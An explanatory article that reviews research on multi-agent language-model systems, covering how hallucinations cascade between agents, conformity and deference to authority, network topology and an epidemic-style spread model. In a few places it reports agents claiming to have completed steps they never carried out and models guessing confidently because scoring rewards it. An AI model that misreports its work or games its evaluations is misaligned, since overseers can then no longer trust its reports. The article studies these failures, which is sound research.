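# Hallucination, scaling and missing multimodal support in multi-agent language-model systems

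## What are multi-agent language-model systems, and which three failures recur in them?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An agent is such a model running in a loop with instructions, a memory and usually some tools, such as web search or code execution, so that it can take steps towards a goal. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they exchange messages or share files while working on one task. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, surveyed early systems and found developers using them to write software, coordinate robots, debate exam questions and simulate a town. Developers use multiple agents mostly to divide the work. For example, they can instruct one agent to write code and another to test it.

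*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) divides one turn of the loop into steps. The agent makes a plan from its goal and its current record of the situation, turns the plan into an action (often a tool call), takes in the result, stores it in memory and updates its record. In a multi-agent system, the agent also sends a message to its neighbours after the action.

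An agent's output depends on its training and its context, which is all the text and other input the model has when it produces that output. *RADAR* (2026), a paper on designing communication between agents, formally describes the context as two parts. One part holds the agent's role and the record of its work so far. The other holds the task, whatever the agent has retrieved from outside, and the responses of other agents. One agent's output thus becomes part of another's input, and unless the designer adds a label, nothing in the text distinguishes another agent's guess from a line in an audited filing.

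### One report, three agents

Suppose a user asks for a short report on a company that makes industrial pumps. A researcher agent can search the web and open files, an analyst agent can run calculations, and a writer agent produces the final text.

The researcher starts with a context that contains its instructions and the user's request. It searches and then opens the annual report, so its context now also holds the search results and the report's two hundred pages. Then it writes a half-page note: revenue was €210 million in 2024 and €240 million in 2025, most of it from pumps for water utilities. The program that runs the system copies this note, but not the annual report, into the analyst's context. The analyst calculates that revenue grew by 14 per cent, and the program copies this figure to the writer, which turns it into prose.

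If the researcher swaps two digits and gives the 2025 revenue as €420 million, it has hallucinated, meaning it has made a fluent statement that is false or that the available evidence does not support. The analyst has no other figure for that year in its context, so it correctly calculates that revenue has doubled. The writer then opens the report with the false claim that the company doubled its sales in a year, although neither the writer nor the analyst made a mistake of its own.

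Other problems appear when the job grows. The user wants six regions covered, so the designer expands the system to ten agents by using six researchers and adding a second analyst and an editor. Two researchers download the same filing. One researcher reports by calendar year and another by the company's financial year, and the analysts add the figures together. Each researcher is assigned a region, but none is told to cover debt, so the report omits it. Ten agents also cost much more to run than three.

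*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a real log. The task was to build a file-transfer tool. A reviewer agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester agent instead added tests for an unrelated squaring function, and the next review accepted them. The last exchange was coherent in isolation, but by then the agents had lost track of the requirement.

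The third failure is the loss of information from images, audio and other non-text sources when agents pass it on as text. The annual report has a chart of quarterly sales with no figures printed on it. The researcher's model can take in images, and its note describes the chart as showing "steady growth", but sales fell sharply in the third quarter and recovered in the fourth. The analyst then has only those two words from which to assess seasonal risk. Similarly, a transcript of the chief executive's call with investors includes the answer about a lawsuit but omits the long pause before it. Systems that can take in or produce images, audio, video or physical action as well as text are multimodal. Even a team made up entirely of multimodal agents can lose this information if they send each other only written messages.

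### Who receives whose messages

The researcher, analyst and writer form a chain. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive messages from which others. It is usually drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that receives its output. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) adds a schedule of which agents respond in each round, because this also matters. The descriptions below follow that paper and *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of information leaks between agents.

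| Topology | Who receives whose messages | The company report in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Output passes along a line, from each agent to the next | Researcher, then analyst, then writer |
| Ring | As in a chain, but the last agent also sends its output to the first | The writer's draft goes back to the researcher for another round |
| Star | One central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no direct links | An editor puts questions to each specialist and collects the answers |
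| All-to-all | Every agent receives the output of every other | All three write a draft, receive the other two drafts and revise |

The word "chain" can refer to different designs. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) sets up a chain in which each agent receives the answers of all the agents before it. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, describe a chain in which an agent receives the previous agent's output and the user's original request. In the first design, the writer could compare the researcher's note with the analyst's version of it.

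Guo and colleagues sorted systems under other names: layered, centralised, decentralised and "shared message pool". A star is centralised, and an all-to-all system is fully decentralised. In a shared message pool, agents post to a common board and subscribe to the messages that concern their role. Liu and colleagues still use this four-way classification in late 2026, though real systems do not always fit a single category. Guo and colleagues' example of a message pool is MetaGPT, a framework that casts its agents as the staff of a software company, but *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies it as a chain. Both labels are defensible, since the first describes where the messages are kept and the second the order in which the agents work.

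An orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It often sits at the centre of a star or the top of a hierarchy, though not every system has one. Tran and colleagues distinguish static designs, in which the developer fixes the hand-offs in advance, from dynamic ones, in which a managing agent can adjust them to the task. A central agent makes a system simple to build, but they warn that the whole system may collapse if that agent fails. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Self-Talk* that an overloaded agent at the top delays the work below it, and that an agent that writes summaries for all the others may hallucinate.

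### Two kinds of hallucination, and where they come from

A factuality error is a claim that contradicts the facts or the reference answer. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that names Dammam instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness error is a claim that contradicts, or is not supported by, the agent's own instructions, messages or documents. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) gives the example of a summary with details that the original text lacks. Such a summary is unfaithful even if the details are true.

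In a team, one kind of error can easily occur without the other. The researcher's figure of €420 million was an error of both kinds, since it was false and contradicted the annual report in the researcher's context. The writer's claim that sales had doubled was also false, but it was faithful to the analyst's message, so anyone who checked the writer's text only against the writer's sources would have passed it.

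Lin and colleagues use "hallucination" even more broadly. They apply it to an agent that reports completing a step it never carried out, and they use "communication hallucinations" for exchanges of inaccurate, misleading or fabricated information between agents. The causes they list include false messages, unequal access to information, incompatible message formats and outdated links between agents. Only the false messages are hallucinations in the narrower sense, while incompatible formats and outdated links are closer to coordination problems.

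A false message often starts inside a single model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for. Each model gave a different answer that was specific but wrong, instead of replying that it did not know. Kalai and colleagues attribute such behaviour to two stages in a model's development.

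The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur, so the model can learn them. A birthday follows no pattern, and a little-known person's may appear only once, in an obituary. To turn this into mathematics, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a test of validity: accept a sentence if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test. For arbitrary facts a simpler rule follows:

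share of false answers ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. It does not cover the later training that developers use to lower the error rate.

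The second cause is how developers score their models, which works against that later training. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead lost *L* points, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* was greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point and 75 per cent for three.

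*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations for hallucination. One is that human raters, whose judgments steer part of the later training, prefer answers that agree with them. The other is that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which Xu and colleagues proved in 2024. But OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the statistical argument, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination because it doesn't match the truth, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response.

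A guess matters more once another agent depends on it. The researcher's note gives a revenue figure without any indication of how sure the model was, so the analyst's context contains only the figure.

### The diagnosis of early 2024

Guo and colleagues closed their survey with six headings on challenges and opportunities. Three of them name the failures in the pump company's report.

According to the survey's section "Advancing into Multi-Modal Environment", most work so far had dealt with text, and there was "a notable lack" of systems whose agents interpret and produce images, audio, video or physical actions. The section describes two expected difficulties: processing such different kinds of data, and getting agents to understand each other and respond to more than text. The survey also notes that messages between agents were typically text.

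In *Large Language Model Based Multi-agents* (2024), Guo and colleagues warn under "Addressing Hallucination" of a "cascading effect", in which other agents accept one agent's misinformation and pass it on. Designers would therefore have to manage the flow of information between agents as well as correct individual ones. The survey defines hallucination as factually incorrect text, which excludes faithfulness errors. The preprint says the problem takes on "an added layer of complexity" among several agents, while the shorter conference version makes the stronger claim that the challenge "is amplified". Neither passage cites a measurement of the cascade. Both versions also report that debate between agents can improve factual accuracy, and the preprint credits MetaGPT's fixed procedures and roles with reducing hallucination. The survey does not weigh these benefits against the risk of a cascade.

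"Scaling Up" covers two difficulties with adding agents. Every agent runs on a large model, so each addition takes more computing power and memory. Coordination and communication also become more complex, so Guo and colleagues called for better orchestration: workflows, task assignments and limits on which agents communicate with each other. They did not claim that larger teams do worse, but listed the "scaling laws" of such systems, or how performance changes with the number of agents, as a matter for research.

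This diagnosis dates from early 2024 and concerns systems built on models of GPT-4's generation. It rests on a reading of the literature and on argument. Later surveys repeated much of it. In January 2025 Tran and colleagues wrote of "cascading hallucinations", and the same year Yan and colleagues still listed scalability and multimodal messages among the open challenges. Agreement between the surveys is weak evidence, since they cover much the same papers. Experiments since then have tested each of the three problems more directly.

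Other failures are known too. Guo and colleagues also wrote that agents learned in isolation and that good benchmarks were scarce. Yan and colleagues worried about attackers who tamper with messages, and Liu and colleagues use a catalogue of fourteen kinds of failure.

The three failures also contribute to one another. An analyst agent that needs quarterly figures but has only the words "steady growth" in place of the chart may invent plausible ones, so losing the image leads to a hallucination. In the ten-agent version, more agents receive those figures, and perhaps none has both the figures and the chart in its context. The designer could add an eleventh agent to check every number against the company's filings. It might well catch the €420 million figure, but it would need its own instructions, messages and computing time, and it could not check the quarterly figures unless someone had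 arranged for it to receive the chart.

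## How does one agent's false claim become the belief of the whole group?

In the pump company example, the researcher's false figure of €420 million went down the chain once, and the process ended with the report. Many systems run for several rounds instead. Suppose the designer turns the chain into a ring, so that the writer's draft goes back to the researcher. After the first round, the researcher's context also holds a well-written paragraph about a company that has doubled its sales to €420 million. The researcher's own mistake has come back in another agent's words, with a growth rate added.

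*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having adopted a claim if its output asserts the claim or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. An analyst that writes only "revenue doubled" has adopted the €420 million figure because its conclusion depends on that figure, while a reviewer that writes "the €420 million looks wrong" has only mentioned it. The system reaches false consensus when the average rate of adoption across its agents passes a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds, so a brief agreement that is corrected in the next round does not count.

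### From a guess to apparent confirmation

The researcher's uncertainty can be lost the first time it passes on a result. Suppose the page with the revenue figure is a blurred scan, and the researcher's model gives "240" and "420" almost equal probability. It has to write one number, and its note looks the same as one taken from a legible page. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this confidence laundering, where an uncertain decision becomes a clean piece of text or data that the next agent trusts too much. Structured formats make this worse because a number in the right field of a form looks as if someone has checked it. With every model they tested, the receiving agents were less overconfident when the message included a signal of the sender's uncertainty.

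Even if the note expresses some doubt, that doubt can fade as the note is restated. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes an experiment in which models paraphrased a text repeatedly, each time starting from the previous version. The meaning stayed similar on average, but the wording grew more certain. The medical reports in the test changed differently from the other texts, possibly because they had more doubt to lose, with about three times as many hedging words per hundred.

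Restating a claim does not always strip its qualifications. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared flat teams with hierarchical ones, in which a writer agent could be told to revise its draft in response to criticism. Across 43 pairs of final reports, the hierarchical teams hedged more. The agents' instructions probably explain the difference, since a model tends to drop qualifications when it has to paraphrase and adds them when it has to satisfy a critic. However, the extra hedges may not be on the weak claims, and the study's word counts could not distinguish justified doubt from evasion.

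An agent may also change the substance of what it passes on. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested this by giving the receiver either an original sentence of evidence or another agent's restatement of it. Accuracy was 35 to 51 percentage points lower with the restatement. A plain paraphrase by a language model lowered accuracy by at most two points, so rewording alone explained little of the drop. Between 59 and 73 per cent of the restatements came from agents that were supporting a wrong answer at the time, and some restatements added a verdict to the evidence or reversed a warning.

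By the second round of the ring, the researcher has its own note, the analyst's calculation and the writer's draft in its context. All three agree, but they have a single source. Statisticians have a formula for what such agreement is worth, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, apply to language models. If *k* reports have normally distributed errors with a correlation of *r*, they are worth

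*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent reports. Three independent reports are worth three. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth one and a half, and three exact copies are worth one.

Language models often fail to make this discount. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on 80 false statements about invented people, so the models had little evidence beyond the reports they were given. Gemini Pro accepted 76 per cent of the statements when three identical reports supported them, and all of them when the three reports were worded differently. The experimenters then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. With this note, Gemini Flash accepted only 20 per cent of the statements that came with ten identical copies, but still accepted 97 per cent when the wording varied. Two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, barely responded to the note. *Recognizing Study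 Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Naphade's related finding that paraphrased repetition can persuade a model more than distinct documents do.

Agents in a team rarely copy each other word for word. When the analyst and the writer each put the same figure in their own terms, at least some models treat the repetition as new support. Access to the original material does not reliably prevent agents from accepting a false claim. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed of information accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge agent that could consult the original material decided.

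### Majorities and senior roles

A false claim can also spread because many agents hold it, even when the receiving agent would have given the right answer alone. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave a model a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. They tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on nine sets of questions that ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to logic puzzles. On average, the models dropped their own answer for the group's in 13.3 per cent of trials. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering halved this to 6.7 per cent. In 1990, Abrams and colleagues reported a rate of 32 per cent among people.

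Conformity varied widely between models. The small model Llama-3.2-3B conformed in 40.8 per cent of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. Meaningless group labels also affected conformity. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the model being tested to "Group Blue" and the seven others to "Group Green", conformity fell to 4.2 per cent. When all eight were blue, it rose to 16.4 per cent. The models' greater resistance to the green group therefore came from the labels rather than from checking its answer.

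In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. An ally did not have this effect on the models. Facing a wrong majority from their own group, they conformed in 16.7 per cent of trials without an ally, 16.4 per cent with an ally from that group and 21.4 per cent with an ally from the other group. So a designer who adds one sceptical agent to a team can't assume that it will make the others more likely to disagree.

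The size of the majority also matters. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one model among six other agents. In one version of the test, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9 per cent to 32.6 per cent when the largest bloc of agreeing agents shrank from six to three. But Qwen2-72B conformed more often when the bloc shrank from six to five, which again suggests that a lone dissenter can increase conformity. *CONCAT* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which models with a confident initial answer tended to resist the group.

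A group can settle on a false answer even when most of its agents start with the right one. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which seven agents in a densely connected network discuss whether spiders approach people. Four start with the right answer and three with the wrong one, and all are unsure, with stated confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. Then a plausible but weak explanation starts to circulate, that the spiders are only heading for the nearest cover. By the third round the group has settled on the wrong answer, and the agent that had been most confident of the right one now backs the wrong one with a confidence of 0.80. This single case doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

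A group can adopt one agent's position without a majority behind it if the other agents defer to that agent's seniority. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated teams with fixed roles, instructions and goals, and changed only features of the interaction, such as whether one agent appeared to have authority. When one did, agents later in the workflow consistently abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position. Agents assigned to safeguard the process often did the same. In separate discussions with repeated rounds, the majority's view tended to prevail even when the moderator agent had initially opposed it.

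Many tests of deference are artificial. As *Belief in Authority* (2026) points out, earlier researchers mostly inserted a phrase such as "I am an expert" and recorded a single response, so they could not observe how deference develops over a conversation. Better experiments will not solve another problem, which is that developers want specialist agents to follow the orchestrator's instructions, but the orchestrator sends instructions and factual claims in the same messages. For example, one paragraph may contain both "Cover the Asian market" and "revenue was €420 million". An agent strongly inclined to follow the instruction may well accept the figure too.

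### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues borrowed the mathematics of epidemics to describe how these influences add up across a network. Their model follows one false claim. Each agent *i* has a number *sᵢ*(*t*) between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it adopts the claim in round *t*. The spread probability β is the chance that one agent that has adopted the claim brings a given recipient to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, whether because it corrects itself, checks a source or simply stops mentioning it. The update rule is

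*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*sⱼ*(*t*))]

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose messages reach agent *i*. The term before the plus sign covers an agent that already held the claim and has kept it. The rest covers an agent that did not hold the claim and now picks it up. Each expression (1 − β*sⱼ*) is the chance that one particular sender fails to pass on the claim. Multiplying these gives the chance that all the senders fail, and subtracting the result from one gives the chance that at least one succeeds. With β = 0.2, an agent that hears the claim from one colleague adopts it with probability 0.2. If it hears the claim from four, the probability is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59.

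While few agents hold the claim, the rule simplifies. The chance of adoption is then close to β times the sum of the senders' probabilities, and almost every agent is still free to adopt. Over many rounds the amount of adoption multiplies by roughly the same factor each time:

growth factor = 1 − δ + βρ(*A*)

Here *A* is a table of the network, with a 1 wherever one agent receives another's messages and a 0 elsewhere, and ρ(*A*) is its spectral radius. The claim grows from a small start if this factor is greater than one, that is, when βρ(*A*) > δ.

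The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. If every agent forwards a copy of each letter it receives to everyone on its list each round, the spectral radius is the factor by which the number of letters grows per round in the long run. In a one-way ring, each letter produces one new letter, so the factor is 1. In an all-to-all network of five agents, each letter produces four, so the factor is 4. In a two-way star with one hub and four specialists, a letter at the hub becomes four letters, and each of those returns to the hub as one. The number of letters quadruples every two rounds, so the factor per round is 2.

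### Five agents, worked through

The example uses five agents, with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, so a message leads an agent to adopt the false claim one time in five, and an agent that holds the claim drops it three times in ten. The last column shows the values we get by applying the full update rule until they stop changing.

| Topology | ρ(*A*) | Growth factor per round | Adoption in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
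| One-way ring | 1 | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 | None |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | About 19 per cent of agents on average |
| All-to-all | 4 | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 | About 56 per cent of agents on average |

In the ring, the expected number of agents that hold the claim shrinks from 1 to about 0.51 after five rounds and 0.27 after ten. The claim dies out even though the agents are no more sceptical than in the other designs. In the all-to-all network, the number grows by half per round at first, then more slowly as fewer agents are left to convert. A network can therefore meet the growth condition without every agent ending up with the false claim. With a threshold of 80 per cent, neither the star nor the all-to-all network would reach false consensus at these values.

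The numbers are averages over many runs. In a single all-to-all run, there is about a 12 per cent chance (0.8⁴ × 0.3) that all four recipients ignore the claim and its author drops it, so that it vanishes in the first round.

With ten agents, the ring's spectral radius is still 1, but the star's rises to 3 and the all-to-all network's to 9. If β and δ stayed the same, the growth factors would be 0.9 for the ring, 1.3 for the star and 2.5 for the all-to-all network.

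A one-way chain can never meet the growth condition, even though it can carry an error to its end. Letters sent down a chain stop at the last agent, so the spectral radius is 0 and the condition becomes 0 > δ, which is never true. But if each of five agents works once and hands on its result, and each hand-off transmits the error with probability 0.9, the last agent adopts it with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. In the pump company's chain, the last agent writes the report. An error can therefore do harm in a single pass, whereas the condition tests only whether a claim can sustain itself by circulating in the network.

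Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology, and fitted β and δ to the results. The false claim reached 92 per cent coverage in the one-way chain, even though the chain's spectral radius was 0. It reached 100 per cent in the star and 98 per cent in the all-to-all network. Xie and colleagues present the spectral-radius condition as a rule of thumb for early analysis and warn against using it as a calibrated forecast of risk.

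### Three weaknesses in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, using teams of three or four agents. They set up LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as networks in which all agents share one conversation. They planted an error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that acts first. This gave every system the same starting point, which would be hard to arrange with errors that arise by chance.

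They call the result cascade amplification. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the false notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents adopted it, with large differences between runs. The error advanced one agent at a time in the chains, while in LangGraph it reached most of the team by the second step, after the hub agent had adopted it. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

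The second weakness they found is sensitivity to hubs. They planted the error either in the central agent of a star or in one of the specialists. When it started in the central agent, it spread to 100 per cent of the team in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When it started in a specialist, it spread to 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. The worked example suggests why. In the five-agent star with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, a claim that starts at the hub has 1.5 expected adopters after one round. A claim that starts with a specialist has only 0.9, because the hub must adopt it before it can spread to the others. The experiment covers only two frameworks, but the result is plausible for any design in which specialists can reach each other only through the centre.

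Xie and colleagues call the remaining weakness "consensus inertia", meaning that an error becomes harder to remove the longer a team works with it. They corrected the error at different steps and counted the rounds of work it had already contaminated. The count was 1.0 for a correction at step two, 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. The idea is sensible, since later agents build plans, code and test criteria on the false premise, and a correction then conflicts with all of them. But the measure mostly reflects how long the experimenters waited to correct the error. It shows how much work there is to undo, not that agents resist a late correction more strongly than an early one.

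The near-total cascades are also partly due to where the error was planted. Models treat their standing instructions as binding, so an agent that repeats a notice from them is partly doing what its developers want. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the final product. It almost never did in most settings, though the main exception, MetaGPT's mathematics tasks, had a rate of 46.7 per cent. Claims that appeared to carry authority reached the final product in at least 85 per cent of runs in every framework but CrewAI. This fits Huang and colleagues' findings on deference, and it suggests that an unremarkable error is much less likely to spread through a whole team than the 100 per cent figures imply.

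### How far the model's assumptions hold

The model closely fits the five-agent measurements, but this is a weak test. Xie and colleagues adjusted two numbers, β and δ, to match four data points per topology. They also tracked a random codeword instead of a false claim. A codeword is neither true nor false, so no agent had a reason to retract it, and the fitted recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025. At such low rates, almost any network with a loop meets the growth condition. The experiment therefore barely tested the model's prediction that a claim dies out when recovery outpaces spread.

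The update rule also treats every exposure as independent, so the fourth colleague to repeat a claim is as likely to persuade an agent as the first. Xie and colleagues' fitted values of β give a reason to doubt this. The researchers interpret β as the agents' susceptibility, separate from the network around them. If so, it should be about the same in every topology, but it was 0.92 in the chain, where an agent hears from one colleague, and 0.37 in the all-to-all network, where it hears from four. Repeated exposures may overlap, so each adds less than an independent one would. Longer conversations, in which a codeword is easier to overlook, could also have lowered the all-to-all value.

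Evidence on conformity suggests another way in which exposures are not independent. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, going from five agreeing agents to six produced an especially large change. If exposures were independent, each additional supporter would add less than the one before, because fewer undecided cases would remain. Unanimity seems to have an effect of its own, which a rule that multiplies separate chances cannot reproduce.

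Agents may also share errors before they exchange any messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conformity, in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes, from "monoculture collapse", in which agents that run on similar models fail on the same inputs. If three copies of one model misread the same blurred scan, the false claim starts with three agents at once. Xie and colleagues' model can represent this with three starting points, but its value of β would still treat the three errors as independent.

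Some recent models can weigh dependent reports well if told how the reports relate. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them exactly how strongly each source's reports depended on one another. When the reports were independent, the estimates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right, and an instruction to count each source only once made them worse. The same instruction improved the estimates of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when each source's reports were pure copies. In most teams, no one gives the agents this information. The researcher in the ring receives a draft containing the €420 million figure, with no indication that the figure came from the researcher.

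Xie and colleagues acknowledge that using a single β for all agents and all senders is another simplification. Soffer and colleagues found that one model conformed more than twice as often as any other, and that a meaningless group label could change the conformity rate by a factor of four. A claim from an orchestrator probably has a higher β than the same claim from a specialist, so a star network may be more exposed than its spectral radius suggests.

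Perhaps the model's largest omission is a competing true claim. It tracks one false claim through a population that otherwise holds no view, and it represents correction only as the constant δ. In a real team, some agents may have the right figure and argue for it. *CONCAT* criticizes conformity experiments on similar grounds, since most of them confront a model with unanimous or carefully controlled opposition instead of a mixture of right and wrong answers. A fuller model would include the true claim and let the two compete. The results with allies and dissenters suggest that a lone correct agent would often lose, at least if it offered only an answer.

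Evidence could change that, but a constant δ doesn't show where the evidence comes from. In the ring, only the researcher has the annual report in its context. If it rereads the report when the draft comes back, it can correct the €420 million figure in one step. The analyst and the writer can't find the error by rereading the figure.

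## Do agents working together hallucinate more than one agent alone?

Some measurements find that teams of agents hallucinate more than a single agent, and others find that they hallucinate less. The agents can pass a correction around the ring in the same messages that spread the false €420 million figure. Whether a team ends up with more false claims than a single agent depends mainly on which models it uses and what they can check.

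Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, made the most direct comparison so far. They tested single models and teams built from copies of the same model on three clinical tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. The systems also had to explain their answers. A judge model split each explanation into single claims and checked them against the patient's notes or, for the exam questions, against a reference explanation and a library of medical texts. Most earlier studies scored only the final answer.

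The teams followed three designs. In the panel, a moderator combined the views of three specialists. In the debate, three agents exchanged answers for two rounds before another agent wrote the final answer. In the hierarchy, three agents made proposals, three more revised them and a seventh combined the results. Testing each design with four models on three tasks gave 36 comparisons between a team and a single agent. Teams hallucinated clearly less than the single agent in four comparisons and clearly more in eight. In the other 24, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

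All four decreases came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases were spread over the other three. The exam questions show the contrast between the model that gained most and the one that lost most:

| Share of claims that were hallucinated | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 15.3% | 29.7% |
| Panel | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 35.1% |
| Hierarchy | 13.6% | 32.5% |

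No design changed either model's rate much from its single-agent rate, and the gap between the models was much larger than any effect of working together. Increasing each design from three agents to seven made little difference. Llama-3.2-3B conformed most often of the models in Soffer and colleagues' tests, which may partly explain why it did badly in groups.

The teams scored higher than a single agent on the tasks themselves in 23 of the 36 comparisons. A team can therefore choose the right answer more often while giving more false reasons for it. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, for example, answered 87.5 per cent of the exam questions correctly alone and 89.5 per cent in its best team. Its panel made fewer claims that the references contradicted (4.9 per cent, down from 5.6) but more that they could neither confirm nor refute (17.4 per cent, up from 14.7). Jang and colleagues count these unverifiable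 claims as fabrications, which overstates the problem somewhat because true claims missing from the library also count.

### A chain whose score fell

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracked hallucination through 500 chains of two or three agents, on ten subjects ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version. The paper measured the amplification factor, which is the amount of hallucination at the end of a chain divided by the amount at the start, so a value below one means hallucination fell overall.

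In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, an amplification factor of 0.64. In the two-agent chains, the factor was 0.84. Factual accuracy also fell in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. It would be strange for answers to become much less hallucinatory and slightly less accurate at once, so whether the lower hallucination scores are strong evidence that agents correct each other depends on what the score measures.

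The paper defines the hallucination score in two ways but uses the same symbol for both. One definition compares a claim with every reference fact on its subject. It converts the similarities into probabilities with an exponential function, then measures their Jensen–Shannon divergence from an ideal in which the best-matching fact has a probability of 1. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and at most ln 2 (about 0.69) with natural logarithms. A claim that matches no reference fact closely enough gets a score of 1.

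This definition gives poor marks to perfect claims. Suppose there are ten reference facts, and a claim has a similarity of 1 to one of them and 0.2 to each of the others. The probability on the matching fact is

e¹ / (e¹ + 9e⁰·²) = 2.72 / 13.71 ≈ 0.20

and the remaining 0.80 is spread over the nine facts that the claim does not match. The divergence compares both sets of probabilities with their average, which puts 0.60 on the matching fact:

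½ [0.20 ln(0.20/0.60) + 0.80 ln 2 + ln(1/0.60)] ≈ 0.42

A claim that repeats a reference fact exactly scores 0.42, the same as the first agent's average in the experiment. This happens because similarities lie in a narrow range, so their exponentials differ too little to concentrate the probability on one fact. Even if the claim had zero similarity to the other nine facts, it would score 0.40.

The reported results don't come from this formula, however. The paper's list of metrics describes the hallucination score as a combination of reference matching and a language model's judgment, which is the other definition:

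score = *w* × rule score + (1 − *w*) × judge score

The judge score is a model's estimate of how likely the claims are to be unsupported. The rule score rises as a claim gets further from its closest reference fact and as it gets closer to a stored list of typical hallucinations. The weight *w* shifts towards the rule score when the references match the answer well.

The finding therefore survives the flaw in the divergence formula, but the combined score has a similar problem. The rule score for a claim is

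[(1 − *s*) + *λψ*] / (1 + *λ*)

where *s* is the similarity to the closest reference fact, *ψ* the resemblance to a typical hallucination, and *λ* the weight on that resemblance. The method calculates *ψ* with a function that turns a raw resemblance of zero into 0.5. If *λ* is 1, a claim that matches a reference perfectly and resembles no known hallucination gets a rule score of 0.25. A final average of 0.272 therefore doesn't mean that 27 per cent of the claims were false. An answer could also lower its score by moving closer to the wording of the reference facts, without correcting anything.

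The study's results depend a good deal on the scoring method. When Jamshidi and colleagues removed single components of that method, the final score rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338. These components are not used to write the answers, so the change came from the measurement. The largest increase was 0.066, compared with a total fall of 0.150 along the chain.

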